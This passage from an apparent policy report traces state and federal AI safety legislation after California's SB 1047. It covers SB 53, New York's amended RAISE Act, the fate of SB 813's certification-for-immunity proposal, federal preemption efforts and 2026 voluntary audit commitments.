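The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed to the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association took the softer position of opposing it unless Wiener amended it further, but thanked him for the changes he had made. They still wanted more flexible reporting deadlines and at least 60 days to correct violations, and objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also feared that hackers could steal the confidential risk summaries from the state.

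Their complaint about coverage is harder to reconcile with the earlier campaign against SB 1047. In 2024 CalChamber's pollsters had told Californians that the bill might impose enormous fines on small startups, but in 2025 CalChamber and its allies complained that SB 53 did too little to cover small developers. They quoted the expert report's warning that thresholds based on a company's size "may inadvertently ignore key players", and cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had built a leading model with a relatively small organisation. The criticism was sound and matched Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but the obvious remedy was to impose the full set of duties on more small companies.

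The Senate passed the final text of the lighter bill, SB 53, by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, close to the 30–9 vote for SB 1047 a year earlier. The important difference was Newsom's support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that he presented the bill as a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal law.

### How New York adopted California's rules

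New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law also required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers.

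Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The new text removed the ban on deployment, the audit and the whistleblower section, and cut the fines by 90%. It copied many of California's definitions and nearly all of California's list of what a safety framework must cover. Losing the whistleblower section mattered less than losing the audit, because New York's general employment law still protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

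New York's amended law, unlike California's, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, publish annual safety reports and charge large developers for its costs. The office is much like the Frontier Model Division, which critics of SB 1047 had attacked for months. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York.

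Filing this statement is closer to registering a business than to getting a license. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, the statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The law does not let the office reject a statement because it thinks a model is dangerous. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid costs.

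New York's office suggests that a new regulator could be acceptable in itself. The law describes the new requirements the office may add as reporting and publication requirements, and does not expressly let it judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Division could not block a release either, but the early drafts of SB 1047 would have let it dictate safety practices, and the June draft would have let it choose the auditors who could.

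### SB 813 and the offer of legal protection

California also considered a very different, market-friendly bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which would have protected developers from lawsuits if they passed a private safety inspection. It resembled the safe harbour that Dean Ball had suggested in early 2025.

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct. Certifiers were supposed to check that developers had used "heightened care", a higher standard than SB 1047's reasonable care.

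Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the plan as a way to manage risk while preserving free-market incentives, though it warned against setting fixed expectations about regulation too early. The foundation publishes Reason magazine, which had criticised SB 1047. A voluntary certificate is an appealing compromise for someone who distrusts both regulators and juries.

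The Judiciary Committee's staff were much more sceptical. They wrote that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. They also found the safeguards on certifiers weak, because an applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry and the Attorney General could not change the applicant's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

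CalChamber and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill. The lawyers had a clear interest in opposing it, since a certificate could have ended their clients' cases. CalChamber's opposition is more surprising because its members could have used the protection. It may have opposed the bill because certification could have become mandatory in practice if juries or customers began to treat companies without a certificate as careless.

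SB 813's legal protection for developers shrank as the bill advanced. If a certified medical program recommended the wrong dose and a patient was injured, the March text would have let the developer defeat the patient's negligence claim by producing the certificate. By May, the certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the patient could have tried to disprove it. The appropriations committee held the bill on 23 May, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* shows no further progress until January 2026.

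McNerney then revived the bill, replacing the original system with a state commission on AI standards. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) still listed opposition from technology trade associations, even though that version did not require developers to hire an auditor. The final text dropped the commission as well. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records an Assembly vote of 67–6, and no senator voted against the final version.

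Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how private auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to use. In the medical example, the court could consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 used almost the same words for its four factors. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

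SB 813 therefore became law without its distinctive offer of immunity in return for private auditing, which the legislature accepted only as a voluntary measure. Its history also shows that business groups do not necessarily support a rule because it leaves safety to the market. CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 when that bill would have increased liability, also opposed SB 813 when it would have reduced liability.

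By the time SB 813 passed, Anthropic wanted much stricter rules. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quoted, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders, and wrote that the release of models that failed should be "blocked or reversed". This is close to licensing and goes well beyond the court orders that had worried Anthropic in SB 1047. The timing was consistent with Anthropic's August 2024 estimate that best practices might be ready for firm rules in two or three years.

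### Federal preemption and the 2026 elections

The campaign against state regulation continued despite lighter state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's objection to "50 discordant" state rules. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. Cooley advised companies to keep complying, because California's and New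 York's laws would remain in force unless Congress or the courts acted.

By then, the complaint about conflicting rules was weaker for frontier models. New York had copied so much of California's text that a company could use largely the same safety framework in both states, though it would still have to follow the shorter deadline for most incident reports and New York's filing rules. To avoid conflict with federal rules, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. It also blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. None of this could satisfy opponents who thought states should not regulate frontier AI at all.

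Some of those opponents turned to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political organisation that started with more than $100 million and favoured a national framework over separate state rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

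The industry's campaign spending does not seem to have achieved much. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections while groups favouring AI safety did well. It also thought that AI was the deciding issue in few races, so the results are weak evidence of what voters wanted from an AI law. But the spending suggests that replacing liability with disclosure had not satisfied the industry's most determined opponents of state rules.

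### SB 53's first year and the return of outside audits

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies can be penalised only through a lawsuit by the Attorney General, which would normally be public. But incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first anonymised summaries are due from January 2027, so in December 2026 outsiders still had little official information about what companies had reported.

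Outside audits returned through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

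This is the closest any later measure came to SB 1047's audit rule. Both rest on the idea that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety work. Both also put auditors to work before the relevant standards were complete. SB 1047's audits would have begun a year before the deadline for the state's first auditing rules.

SB 1047 would have applied to any company that trained a covered model, while the accord applies only to companies that agree to it. The bill would also have required developers to publish the audit report, and a court could have ordered a reluctant company to hire an auditor. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may anger the White House or embarrass itself, but the promise alone is not legally enforceable.

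California's SB 53 could make part of the promise enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If such a developer wrote a yearly outside audit into its framework and then skipped it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer could avoid the penalty by removing the audit from its framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.
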